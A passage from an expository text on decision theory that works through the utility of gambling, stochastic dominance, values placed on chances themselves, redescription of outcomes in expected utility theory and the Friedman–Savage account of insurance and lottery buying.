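Such a term needs limits. If the pleasure can depend in any way on the gamble and the sure amount, we can explain any choice by assuming enough pleasure or displeasure. Diecidue and colleagues point out that this would explain even circular preferences.

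The economist John Conlisk proposed a more limited version in 1993. He considered gambles with two outcomes and an average of zero, and assumed that the pleasure they bring is always small. For example, if the previous section's woman with $100,000 and logarithmic utility enjoys any bet as much as an extra dollar, she will accept fair coin-flip bets of up to about $447. For larger bets, the risk outweighs the enjoyment. Conlisk also surveyed experimental evidence that people take such risks with small sums. His model can't explain the Allais choices, though, because someone who enjoys gambling has no reason to pay extra for certainty.

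### How a constant thrill leads to dominated choices

In Diecidue and colleagues' model, a gamble is worth the expected value of u over its outcomes, and a sure outcome x is worth v(x). The difference u(x) − v(x) measures how much the agent enjoys gambling, or dislikes it if the difference is negative. For Clara, v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 5.

If u and v rank outcomes in the same order, an agent in this model respects stochastic dominance only if the two functions can be the same, which leaves no utility of gambling at all. The proof compares a sure outcome with gambles that are almost certain to yield it:

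1. Take an outcome x and a worse outcome y. However small p is, x for sure dominates a gamble that yields y with probability p and otherwise x.
2. The gamble is worth p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x), which approaches u(x) as p shrinks to zero.
3. If u(x) were greater than v(x), the gamble would be worth more than the sure x once p was small enough, and the agent would prefer a dominated gamble. So u(x) can't be greater than v(x).
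4. Now replace y with an outcome z that is better than x. The gamble dominates the sure x, and its value again approaches u(x) as the chance of the better prize shrinks to zero. If u(x) were less than v(x), the agent would turn down a gamble that could only improve on x. So u(x) can't be less than v(x).
5. Therefore u(x) = v(x) whenever some outcome is worse than x and another is better. If x is the best possible outcome, v(x) could still be higher than u(x). But the agent already prefers x to any gamble that might yield something worse, so lowering v(x) to u(x) changes none of its preferences. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the worst outcome.

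Clara violates dominance at the third step. To her, a 95% chance of $50 is worth $47.50 + $5 = $52.50, so she prefers it to a sure $50. The fourth step rules out the opposite attitude, a dislike of gambling.

Adding a risk function does not remove the problem. Diecidue and colleagues extend their result to Quiggin's theory and most similar theories, as long as the weights always rise with probability and don't jump near zero or one. If the second traveller, whose risk function is r(p) = √p, shared Clara's $5 thrill, he would value an 82% chance of $50 at √0.82 × $50 + $5 = $50.28, and so prefer even that gamble to a sure $50.

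The proof works because Clara gets the full $5 of pleasure from any risk, however slight. Diecidue and colleagues defend this jump as psychologically plausible, since people see risky and riskless options as different in kind. But few people would get a thrill from a one-in-a-million chance of losing a dollar, and almost every supposedly sure payment carries some risk that small.

An agent who enjoys gambling can avoid dominated choices only if the pleasure shrinks fast enough as the risk shrinks. Suppose the pleasure is worth a tenth of the gamble's standard deviation. A 99.5% chance of $50 then gives the agent roughly 35 cents' worth of pleasure and lowers the expected payout by only 25 cents, so the agent still prefers it to a sure $50, even though the gamble can never pay more.

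The pleasure does fade fast enough if it is worth half the average gap between two independent draws from the gamble. Two flips for $100 or nothing differ by $100 half the time, so the average gap is $50 and the pleasure is worth $25. An agent who values each dollar equally would then value the flip at $75, as did the earlier agent with the risk function 2p − p². That agent values any gamble at the average of the better of two draws, which exceeds the gamble's own average by half the average gap. The two agents therefore agree about every gamble, and since the earlier agent's preferences respect dominance, the second agent's do too. Nobody could tell from their choices among gambles which of them enjoys the risk and which gives extra weight to the better outcomes. One would have to ask them, or change how exciting a gamble is without changing its prizes or odds.

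### Betting before an exam

In *Experimental Evidence for Attractions to Chance*, Albers, Pope and colleagues tried to vary only the excitement. They offered 36 students at the University of Bielefeld various sums of money and let them add a fair roulette bet on colour, at any stake they chose. The median stake was 10 marks when the sum was 10 marks, 50 when it was 100 and 200 when it was 1,000. When the sum was 100,000 marks, 20 of the students bet nothing.

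Convex utility or extra weight on winning could explain why the students accepted fair bets. But they also said how much they would stake if the wheel spun just before an oral examination. Most lowered their stake and nobody raised it, although the money and the odds were the same. For a spin just after the examination, about half kept their original stake and six raised it.

Albers and colleagues conclude that the students bet because they enjoyed the tension of not yet knowing the result, and that students about to take an exam were already tense and wanted less tension from a bet. The experiment is good evidence that the students' expected feelings affected their stakes, but weaker evidence that those feelings were pleasant, because a student might also bet less before an exam to avoid the distraction of losing. The incentives were also weak. The experimenters paid only one randomly chosen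 student for each question about small sums, and they backed the large sums only with lotto coupons, none of which won.

### A bet that cannot win

Some roulette players bet the same amount on odd and on even at the same time. If the ball lands on any number from 1 to 36, one bet wins exactly what the other loses. Zero counts as neither odd nor even, so both bets lose. Someone who puts $10 on each therefore has 36 chances in 37 of breaking even and one chance of losing $20, so not betting dominates in terms of money.

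Diecidue and colleagues show that a small, constant joy of gambling is enough to explain the bet. Let v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, so that gambling is worth an extra dollar. If the bettor stakes X on odd and X on even, the gamble is worth

(36/37)(0 + 1) + (1/37)(−2X + 1) = 1 − 2X/37.

Not betting is worth 0, so she prefers to bet whenever X is below $18.50. With $10 on each, the bet is worth about 46 cents to her.

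She can reply that the charge of incoherence is based only on her money. If the outcome also includes her enjoyment, betting gives her a dollar's worth of fun and a small chance of losing $20, while not betting gives her neither, so neither option dominates the other. On average, she loses 54 cents for a dollar's worth of fun. If she had to stake $20 on each bet, her average loss would be $1.08 and she should refuse.

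The same reply answers the proof. As p shrinks to zero, Clara's gamble approaches "$50 after some suspense" rather than plain $50, so u($50) and v($50) can differ because they value different outcomes.

Diecidue and colleagues accept a similar defence of people who avoid gambles because they are inconvenient. Someone who can collect a sure payment at once but must sign a contract before taking a gamble has a good reason to prefer the payment, and she violates dominance only in a narrow sense. By the same reasoning, the pleasure of betting can count as a reason to gamble.

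Repeating the bet doesn't expose a mistake either. Over a hundred rounds with $10 on each side, the bettor loses $54 on average and gets $100 worth of fun, provided she doesn't get bored. The previous section's results about background risk show only that her bets can be dominated in total wealth, and she is knowingly giving up wealth for fun.

But the gambler's pleasure has to be real, since otherwise one could excuse any choice by adding an imaginary thrill to its outcomes. She must also understand the bet. If she enjoys it only because she thinks it might make her richer, explaining the rules to her would end both her pleasure and her reason to play.

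Even if she understands the bet, she could get the same fun for less money. In this model, betting $10 on odd alone also gives her a dollar's worth of pleasure and costs only 27 cents on average, and a one-cent bet would cost even less.

### Playing for pennies, or for nothing

Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that if the pleasure of playing doesn't depend on the stake, millionaires should play poker for pennies. The obvious reply is that pennies don't excite them, so the pleasure must grow with the stake.

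Suppose a bettor gets 0.2√X dollars' worth of pleasure from betting $X on odd in single-zero roulette, and loses X/37 dollars on average. Her best stake is about $13.70, which gives her 74 cents' worth of pleasure for an average loss of 37 cents. Above about $55, the average loss exceeds the value of the pleasure. If the casino adds a second zero to the wheel, the average loss rises from 1/37 to 1/19 of her stake, and her best stake falls to about $3.60. Someone who coherently pays for excitement should thus have a preferred stake and reduce it when the odds get worse.

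Many gamblers don't want to use play money, even though it would make the excitement free. In his *Pensées*, Pascal describes a man who enjoys playing cards every day for small stakes. The man would be miserable if someone gave him each morning what he could have won that day, on condition that he didn't play, but he would also be bored if he had to play for nothing.

A gambler like this can still say that he is paying for a thrill. If play money bores him, then real stakes are part of what excites him, much as real height excites a climber. He has to accept the average loss to get that excitement.

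Suppose instead that a game with play money would give him exactly the same thrill, and he still insisted on betting real money at a loss. The thrill couldn't then justify the loss, so he would need another reason, such as a special use for a large win or a risk function that gives extra weight to winning. Without one, he would be paying for something he could have for free, which is a mistake by his own values.

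Pascal also argues that a man who needs real stakes must trick himself to get excited. He has to think that winning a sum would make him happy, even though he wouldn't accept the same sum as payment for not playing. If his pleasure depends on that belief, he can't enjoy the game once he sees that it is false.

But the card player may only need to want to win, without any false belief about what winning will bring. A chess player can badly want to win a game yet get no satisfaction if her opponent doesn't turn up. Likewise, the card player can value $10 won at the table more than $10 handed to him at breakfast, because he also values playing for it.

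### Giving up transitivity instead

Bleichrodt and Schmidt's *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* (2002) proposes a model that respects dominance even if only money counts. The agent compares two gambles by their expected utility under a function u, but uses a different function, v, for both options if at least one is a sure thing. Because each comparison uses a single function, the agent never chooses a dominated option as long as u and v both rise with money.

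The drawback is that preferences can form a cycle. Bleichrodt and Schmidt give an example with an agent who dislikes gambling, but a similar one works for an agent who likes it. Let u(x) = x and v(x) = x², and consider three options: a sure $55, gamble A with an even chance of $40 or $60, and gamble B with an even chance of $0 or $90.

- She prefers A to B, because they average $50 and $45.
- She prefers B to the sure $55, because B has an expected v of 4,050 and the $55 has a v of 3,025.
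- She prefers the sure $55 to A, because A has an expected v of only 2,600.

Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that if u and v rank outcomes in the same order, requiring transitivity reduces their model to expected utility theory. They offer the model mainly as a description of behaviour. They note that people rarely choose a dominated option when the dominance is obvious, which is when the model of Diecidue and colleagues predicts such choices. Experiments have often found preference cycles of the kind Bleichrodt and Schmidt's model allows, although people tend to want to correct a cycle once someone points it out.

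Giving up transitivity does little to justify the preferences of someone who gambles for pleasure. If she takes gamble B, she will feel the same suspense whether she turned down A or the sure $55. Each option therefore has a fixed worth to her in money and enjoyment, and her preferences should follow a single order. The option she turned down would matter more if she cared about an emotion such as regret, which can depend on it.

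### Pleasure and compulsion

People who enjoy an evening of gambling may be enjoying something other than the risk. *Why People Gamble* (Binde, 2013) reviews surveys in which gamblers' motives include money, excitement, social contact and escape from their problems. Someone who goes to a casino for company may be able to find it elsewhere for less money, while a person trying to escape from debts may make them worse.

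The harm from gambling can also go beyond lost money. The economist Alfred Marshall warned in 1890 that the pleasures of gambling tend to produce "a restless, feverish character" unsuited to steady work. If he was right, a gambler who wants to work steadily has to count that effect along with the average loss.

A compulsive gambler may keep betting even though he thinks it costs him too much. Suppose a man asks a casino on Monday to bar him, then slips in on Friday and bets $200. If he rejects the bet both before and after making it, the bet doesn't serve his values, even if he enjoyed the evening. But regret after a loss is poor evidence that he rejects the bet, because he may only dislike losing. Regret after the nights he won, too, would be better evidence.

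This case is awkward for a constructivist, who derives an agent's values from preferences. The request and the bet are both choices, and they conflict, so the constructivist needs a reason to treat one as the better guide to what the man values. A realist can say that Friday's bet does not reflect his values, but still needs evidence of what they are, such as the judgments he makes when calm and well informed.

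Even if the bet is rewarding, it may not fit the gambler's own values. The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats betting on games of pure chance as the prototype of addictions that don't involve a drug, and argues that it maximises reward even though the gambler can expect to lose money. That could be true of a man who would gladly give up both the craving and the thrill if he could. The thrill may explain why he bets, but since he doesn't want it in his life, it can't make the $200 bet a good choice by his own values.

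## Values that are about chances

Some people care about the chances themselves, such as whether everyone had a fair chance at something or whether a success came against the odds. These values can make a gamble better than a sure thing even if nobody feels any thrill or suspense. They also make coherence harder to test, because an agent who may count anything about a gamble as part of its outcome can defend any choice.

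### The parent's coin

Suppose a parent has two children and one indivisible treat. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue that the independence axiom should not govern choices made on behalf of several people. The version with a parent and a treat is from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989).

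If the only possible outcomes are that the daughter gets the treat or that the son does, expected utility theory can't represent the parent's preference for tossing a coin. If each outcome has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as choosing a child. Adding a risk function doesn't help, because the two outcomes are equally good. The toss's weighted value is 10 + r(½) × 0 = 10 for every risk function r.

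The parent wants each child to have an equal chance. If that is worth 2 to her, the toss is worth 12. She would also accept some risk that neither child gets the treat. Suppose a machine gives the children equal chances but destroys the treat with probability q. If equal chances are worth 2 to her even when the treat is lost, using the machine is worth 10(1 − q) + 2, which is more than 10 whenever q is below 20%. She is therefore risk-seeking in treats, since she prefers a 90% chance that one child gets the treat to a certainty of it.

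Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, describe a similar value from the child's side. Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch, but he is outraged until his father decides to toss a coin for it. The chance matters to Bob because having it is part of being treated as his sibling's equal, not mainly because it could get him the watch.

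### A summit against the odds

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Richard Bradley credits Edi Karni with another example, that of a mountain climber who values climbing partly because it is risky. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version, she strongly prefers to avoid death and injury, but a climb with no chance of either is worth little to her. She looks for climbs that are risky enough to require courage but not so risky that they are foolish.

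Suppose the only risk is having to turn back, which is worth 0 to her. Reaching a summit she was certain to reach is worth 10. If her chance of reaching the summit was p, success is worth 10 + 20(1 − p), so the climb as a whole is worth p × [10 + 20(1 − p)].

| Chance of reaching the summit | Value of reaching it | Value of the climb |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 12 | 10.8 |
| 75% | 15 | 11.25 |
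| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 25% | 25 | 6.25 |

The climber likes a 75% chance of reaching the summit best. She values a summit reached at those odds more than one she couldn't miss, and no climb guarantees her the better outcome. So if the odds count as part of the outcome, neither the 75% climb nor the certain one dominates the other. She seems to fail the dominance test only if we ignore the odds and count just whether she reaches the summit, because then the certain climb dominates.

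Stefánsson and Bradley argue that the climber values the risk itself. To the objection that she takes risks only for excitement, pride or the respect of other climbers, they reply that she would value a simulated climb much less, even if it were equally exciting, and that she is proud of facing danger because she already thinks it worth facing.

The reply is convincing about excitement, but it doesn't show that she values low odds for their own sake. Suppose the park lets her attempt an easy peak only if she wins a draw, and her chance of winning is 75%. Her chance of reaching the summit is again 75%, so by the formula she should welcome the draw. She presumably wouldn't, because winning a draw is no achievement. She values a chance of failure only when it comes from the difficulty of the climb.

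### Desirability and its three principles

Stefánsson and Bradley build their theory on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. For instance, the desirability of "I will have a pet" depends on how much I would like having a dog or a cat and how likely I would be to get each.

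They add chance propositions, such as "the chance that I win $100 is one half". A chance here is an objective probability, which may differ from the agent's degree of belief. Let W be the proposition that the agent wins, L that he loses, and C that his chance of winning is p. If V stands for desirability and P for degree of belief, Jeffrey's rule gives

V(C) = P(W given C) × V(W and C) + P(L given C) × V(L and C).

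The rest of the argument concerns three principles:

- The Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, tells an agent who knows the chance of something to believe in it to exactly that degree. So P(W given C) = p.
- Chance Neutrality holds that once the result is settled, its earlier chance makes no difference to its desirability. So V(W and C) = V(W), and V(L and C) = V(L).
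- Linearity holds that the desirability of a gamble is the average desirability of its prizes, weighted by their chances. So V(C) = pV(W) + (1 − p)V(L).

Under Jeffrey's rule, Chance Neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply Linearity. Stefánsson and Bradley hold that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, so they conclude that it doesn't require Chance Neutrality either.

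One argument for the Principal Principle uses an example in which Alice wants only money and must choose between a 30% and a 20% chance of $100. If she knows these chances but is 20% confident that she would win with the first option and 30% confident that she would win with the second, she will choose the 20% chance, even though the 30% chance dominates it.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue against Linearity with the case of two patients dying of cancer. Treating both might be exactly twice as valuable as treating one, and Linearity would then require indifference between treating one for certain and flipping a coin to treat both or neither. Yet some people would treat one for certain to avoid the risk of treating nobody, and others would prefer the flip because it gives each patient a chance. Stefánsson and Bradley concede that this case assumes we can compare moral values without consulting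 our preferences about gambles, so they rely more on Rabin's theorem. Someone who likes slightly unfair bets can equally use the mirror image of that theorem.

But rejecting Linearity leads to their conclusion only if we keep Jeffrey's averaging rule. Someone could accept the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality but deny that an agent must average the desirability of the possible results, as in Buchak's theory. Rabin's theorem supports both positions equally, so much of the case against Chance Neutrality depends on the direct examples.

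Examples support different answers to whether an outcome's chance matters once the outcome is known. In *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017), Richard Pettigrew describes someone who finds a lottery ticket and knows that it has won. He holds that it would be irrational for her to prefer that the ticket came from a smaller lottery, in which it had a better chance of winning. Stefánsson and Bradley use the example of a fatal disease. Many people think it would be worse to learn that they have a fatal disease that affects one person in a billion than simply to learn that they have a fatal disease.

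A rare disease might be worse because doctors are less likely to have a treatment for it. To exclude such reasons, Stefánsson and Bradley restate Chance Neutrality so that it applies only when the agent already knows every fact except the chances. The found ticket example gives good reason to be neutral about that ticket's odds, but the principle covers all odds, so one reasonable exception refutes it. The parent seems to be such an exception, because even if she knew which child would eat the treat and everything that would follow, she could still care whether the other child had a chance.

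### How someone can like risk as such

The same framework can describe someone who likes risky chances of money. Suppose Victor values every dollar equally and values a chance p of $100 at 100√p. Like the second traveller, he values a fair coin flip for $100 at $70.71 and takes it over a sure $70. He violates Linearity, which would allow the flip only half the value of $100, but he still maximises expected desirability. If having the chance is worth an extra 20.71 to him however the coin lands, a win is worth 120.71 and a loss is worth 20.71, and

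½ × 120.71 + ½ × 20.71 = 70.71.

His extra value could instead belong entirely to winning, like the climber's. A win would then be worth 141.42 and a loss 0, which gives the same average.

Victor and the second traveller agree about gambles with known chances of $100, but they can disagree when the chances are unknown. *What is Risk Aversion?* compares a fair coin with a coin that the bettor considers equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Suppose each bet pays $100 on heads. The second coin gives Victor either a 100% chance of winning, which he values at $100, or no chance, which he values at nothing. He doesn't know which, so he averages the two values and values the bet at $50. The second traveller applies his risk function to his own degrees of belief, which are one half for heads on both coins, so he values both bets at $70.71.

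Economists call a preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. Victor's has the same source as his taste for risk. The first 50 percentage points of chance are worth $70.71 to him and the last 50 only $29.29, so he would rather be sure of a middling chance than risk having none. If he may bet on either side of the strange coin, he should pick the side by tossing a fair coin. He then has a 50% chance of winning however the strange coin is made, and he should pay up to $20.71 to choose this way.

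Someone who likes gambling may find that payment absurd, since he is just as uncertain about the result either way. If so, his taste for risk isn't a desire for objective chances, and Victor's values don't describe him.

### Whether an attitude to risk is a desire

*What is Risk Aversion?* goes further and argues that all attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed. It starts from a common distinction, which Buchak also accepts, that we try to make our beliefs fit the world but try to make the world fit our desires. Risk-averse people try to arrange the world so that they get something tolerable whatever happens, for instance by hedging their bets. Risk-seeking people accept bets that concentrate what they want in fewer possible cases. Both try to make the world fit their attitude to risk, so that attitude looks like a desire.

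Buchak, by contrast, treats the risk function as a measure of how an agent structures the pursuit of her aims. *What is Risk Aversion?* replies that an agent can also want such a structure and try to bring it about.

But people also try to bring about things that they want only as means. A woman who makes sure she is on the fast train so that she arrives early may not care about fast trains at all. The second traveller could say the same about gambles. He takes the flip because he thinks it is the best way to pursue money, and if he loses, he has got nothing that he wanted, whereas Victor has still had a chance that he valued. This difference is a reason to treat the second traveller's attitude as part of how he chooses means, and Victor's as a desire.

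Treating attitudes to risk as desires has one clear advantage over using a single risk function, because it allows a person's attitude to risk to differ between money and health, just as the shape of her desire for each can differ.

Thoma asks in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) whether attitudes to gambles help to define an agent's ends or only give gambles value as means to their outcomes. If they help to define her ends, a critic can't show that she has failed by her own values just by pointing out that she ended up with less money.

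### What would have happened otherwise

Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* lets the value of what happens depend on what could have happened instead. It adds counterfactual propositions, such as "I would have won if I had bet", to the propositions that an agent can find desirable or undesirable, and shows that an agent with such values can still maximise desirability.

Their main example is the Allais problem. Recall that option D guarantees $1 million, while C offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 to the chooser, $5 million is worth 1.2 and plain nothing is worth 0. In the other pair, she prefers A's 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.12, to B's 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.11. If getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worth −2, then C is worth

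0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99,

and she prefers D, which is worth 1. Both popular choices now maximise her average.

With these numbers, the guarantee has to matter so much to her that getting nothing after giving it up is worse than plain nothing by more than the value of a million dollars. If $5 million were worth 1.5 to her, it would have to be worse by more than four times the value of a million. She also has to care about the guarantee itself, not just the missed million, because someone who chooses A and draws the losing ticket would also have won a million by choosing differently.

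Counterfactual values can also favour risk. Suppose someone hates to pass up a bet that would have won. She can take a sure $60 or a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The coin will be tossed either way, and if she takes the $60 and it lands heads, missing the win is as bad to her as losing $30. She therefore values the sure $60 at 60 − ½ × 30 = $45 and the bet at $50, and would take the bet over any sure amount below $65. She could mind missing the win even if she never learned how the coin landed, so her preference need not depend on feeling regret.

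If nobody will toss the coin unless she bets, her reason is weaker. There may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, in which case she can't have missed a win by not betting. Victor's reason is unaffected, because he wants the chance that betting gives him.

### Putting the gamble into the outcome

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that a more thorough redescription lets expected utility theory cover every preference that Buchak's theory covers. He first set out the method in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Instead of assigning utility to "$100", he assigns it to "$100 as a result of this gamble". To find that utility, he takes the utility of $100 for sure and multiplies it by

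(weight that the risk function gives the outcome) / (probability of the outcome).

The second traveller is offered a fair coin flip that pays $50 or $100. His risk function gives the $100 a weight of 0.707, so "$100 from the flip" has a utility of 100 × 0.707/0.5 = 141.42. The $50 gets the remaining weight of 0.293, so "$50 from the flip" has a utility of 50 × 0.293/0.5 = 29.29. The ordinary average of these utilities is 85.36, the same value Buchak's formula gives. On this description, he weights every outcome by its probability and values $100 won from the flip more than a guaranteed $100.

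Pettigrew wants this result because he regards the value an agent puts on an option as an estimate of the value it will produce. Suppose the second traveller values a $100 bet on heads and a $100 bet on tails at 70.71 each. One bet will be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squares of his two errors will add up to about 5,858. If he had valued each bet at 50, they would have added up to 5,000. His estimates are therefore worse than they need to be, however the coin lands. Redescription removes the problem by changing what a win is worth to him.

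Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the agent's choices are not dominated, though his estimates may be. That is a good answer if 70.71 records only how he ranks the bet against sure amounts. If he meant it as a forecast of what the bet would pay, he would be making a mistake.

She also objects that Pettigrew's redescription mixes ends with means. In her account, gambles are means and outcomes are ends, and only ends have value of their own. Pettigrew answers that we often care how an outcome comes about. Following an example from Bernard Williams, he notes that someone may reasonably prefer that a prisoner be killed by a firing squad than by her. This shows that an agent can value an outcome differently depending on the act that leads to it, but not that the second traveller does, since the traveller says that $100 is worth the same to him wherever it comes from.

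Buchak's most damaging objection is that the results of Pettigrew's method depend on where we set the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary. This happens because the method multiplies utilities. The table shows the second traveller's results with the zero set at $0 and then at $100.

| Outcome | Utility if $0 counts as zero | Utility if $100 counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for sure | 50 | −50 |
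| $50 from the flip | 29.29 | −29.29 |
| $100 for sure | 100 | 0 |
| $100 from the flip | 141.42 | 0 |

Both columns fit all the traveller's choices among gambles, but in the first he likes $50 less when it comes from the flip, and in the second he likes it more. If there is a fact about which he prefers, we can't find it with this method. Pettigrew could insist on one natural zero, such as winning nothing, but the traveller's choices don't support that zero over any other. Victor doesn't have this problem, because he has preferences about propositions such as "I win $100 and the chance was one half", and those preferences don't change when the scale does.

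### When no choice is incoherent

Pettigrew at least ties the value of a redescribed outcome to the value of the plain one. Without a rule like this, redescription can make any choice fit expected utility theory. We can rank the agent's options in the order he chooses them, give each option a number that matches its rank, and assign utilities to "this outcome from this option" that average to that number. Each redescribed outcome occurs under only one option, so the utilities assigned for different options can never conflict.

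Even the probabilities become arbitrary. If the second traveller values the $100 coin flip at 70.71, we can say that he believes heads has a 90% chance and gives "$100 from the flip" a utility of 78.57. Or we can say that he believes heads has a 10% chance and gives that outcome a utility of 707.1. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation, and it means we can't tell from his choices what he believes or wants.

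The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits James Dreier with the general objection that the constraints of decision theory become trivial. An example is the earlier gambler, who preferred gamble A to gamble B, B to a sure $55, and the $55 to A. If "$55 instead of A" and "$55 instead of B" are different outcomes, her preferences no longer form a circle. Distinguishing outcomes this way would remove the circle from any other set of preferences too.

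The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, and thinks the theory should allow this. For any pattern of behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and the behaviour serves that goal very well. He is right that behaviour alone never proves incoherence. But few gamblers have such a goal, and a gambler's choices can fail to serve his actual values even if an imaginary agent could coherently make the same choices. A realist about utility can therefore accept Schwarz's point and still criticise the gambler. A constructivist has only the gambler's preferences to go on, so she needs a limit on redescription before she can criticise anyone.

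### Outcomes that nobody could have for certain

Redescription also conflicts with how expected utility theory measures utility. To find the utility of "a summit reached at 75%" by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the climber would have to compare getting that outcome for certain with various gambles. But if she were certain to get it, her chance of reaching the summit would be 100%. The outcome also can't be a prize in a gamble that she wins 40% of the time, because her overall chance of reaching the summit would then not be 75%.

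Savage's version of the theory has the same trouble, since it assumes that for every outcome there is an option that yields it whatever happens. In the Allais problem, one such option would always give the chooser nothing after she had turned down a guaranteed million, even in a choice where no million was on offer. John Broome objected that the axioms then require preferences about things that could not exist. A defender could reply that people can rank impossible options in imagination, but this is a poor answer for anyone who derives utility from choices, because no choice could reveal such a ranking.

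Jeffrey's theory largely avoids the problem because it requires only preferences between propositions, not a sure version of each outcome. For example, "I reached the summit and my chance was 75%" could well be true. Stefánsson and Bradley also leave open which facts and chances can go together, so one can exclude combinations such as winning a bet that had no chance of winning.

### Which differences may count

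Broome also proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule deals well with the circular gambler. She gets the same money and the same lack of suspense whether she takes $55 instead of A or instead of B, so unless she can point to another difference worth caring about, the two count as one outcome and her preferences remain circular.

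The rule also lets the parent distinguish "my son got the treat after a fair toss" from "my son got the treat because I picked him", since fairness is a good reason to prefer the first. It doesn't let the second traveller draw a similar distinction, because he says only the money matters to him. For him, $100 from a flip and $100 for sure are the same outcome, so he still violates the independence axiom.

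However, the rule gives clear answers only to someone who already knows which preferences are rational. If every preference is rational, every difference may count and the theory is trivial again. If only some are, decision theory has to evaluate an agent's ends, which the minimal account of rationality does not do. The rule can't settle the dispute about chances either. A defender of Chance Neutrality will say it is irrational to care about the odds of a toss after it has landed, and will therefore find the parent incoherent. Stefánsson and Bradley will disagree on both points.

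Their own limit is narrower. They complain that calling one result "no watch, fairly" and another "no watch, unfairly" saves Chance Neutrality in name only, because the chances are what distinguish the two results. They would rather drop the principle and say openly that an agent may care about chances. This rules out many arbitrary redescriptions, but without Linearity their theory allows any consistent ranking of gambles with known chances. If Alice said that she loved long odds, she could coherently prefer the 20% chance of $100 to the 30% chance. That choice is a mistake only because we are assuming that she wants nothing but money.

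So applying the dominance test requires evidence of what the agent cares about, and the agent's other reactions can provide some. If the parent values a fair chance, she should be troubled to learn afterwards that the coin had two heads, even though the same child would have got the treat. Likewise, the climber should turn down a fixed rope that would guarantee her the summit. In Jeffrey's theory such reactions count as preferences even when they concern something the agent can no longer choose, so a constructivist can use them too.

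Suppose the second traveller wins his $100 and then learns that his coin had two heads. If he feels he has missed something he wanted, he values the chance itself, and his taste for the flip can be as coherent as the parent's. If he doesn't care, he can't defend his choice by counting the chance as part of the outcome, so he has to defend the extra weight he gave to winning.

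## Seeking risk in some choices and avoiding it in others

Many people insure their homes and also buy lottery tickets. They pay more than their average loss to avoid one risk, and more than the average prize to take another. One set of values could support both choices, though each may also have its own explanation, such as worry about the house or enjoyment of the draw.

### One curve for insurance and lottery tickets

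If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, an expected utility maximiser who cares only about money will never buy a lottery ticket, even at a fair price. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed dropping that assumption while keeping expected utility theory. They drew a utility curve that is concave at low levels of wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high levels. They suggested that extra money matters less and less to someone who stays in the same social class, but enough money to move up a class matters a great deal.

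Suppose Nora has $100,000 and the following utility curve.

| Level of wealth | Utility added by each extra $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Below $80,000 | 3 |
| $80,000 to $200,000 | 1 |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | 2 |
| Above $400,000 | 0.5 |

There is a 1% chance that a fire will destroy $90,000 of her property. The fire would lower her utility by 230 units, 20 for the fall from $100,000 to $80,000 and 210 for the fall from there to $10,000. A 1% chance of losing 230 units is as bad as losing 2.3 units for sure, so she would pay up to $2,300 for insurance against an average loss of $900. Winning $300,000 would add 500 units, so she would also pay about $500 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning it, even though that chance is worth only $300 on average.

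Since both choices follow from one curve, they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Nora wants the lottery ticket for much the same reason the traveller wanted her $100, because a large sum would change her life in a way that small sums can't. But her curve also commits her to gambles that few buyers of lottery tickets would accept, such as staking $20,000 on a one-in-16 chance of ending up with $400,000.

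Harry Markowitz raised objections of this kind in 1952. If Nora had $240,000, she should be eager to bet $160,000 on a fair coin, and should take the bet even if her chance of winning were only 39%. If she had $390,000, she should risk losing $310,000 for a 31-in-32 chance of gaining $10,000. Markowitz thought that people with that much money don't behave this way. And if Nora had less than $80,000, no fair gamble should appeal to her, although many poor people buy lottery tickets.

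The curve has odd consequences for groups too. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an old worry that any two risk-seeking people will bet against each other until something stops them, such as bankruptcy. Two people with Nora's curve and $240,000 each would bet $160,000 against each other, stopping only when one had $80,000 and the other $400,000. Friedman predicted such behaviour in 1953, but Lauzier and colleagues report that his and Savage's curve failed as an account of what people actually do.

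Someone who would welcome all these bets could still have Nora's curve and be coherent. But if she insures her house, buys lottery tickets and refuses to bet $20,000 at fair odds for a chance at a fortune, something other than that curve must explain why she buys the tickets.

Markowitz's own proposal began with questions about gains and debts of different sizes. The people he asked mostly preferred a one-in-ten chance of a dollar to ten cents for sure, but preferred a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. Their attitudes reversed for debts. They would rather owe ten cents for sure than take a one-in-ten chance of owing a dollar, but would rather take a one-in-ten chance of owing $10 million than owe $1 million for sure.

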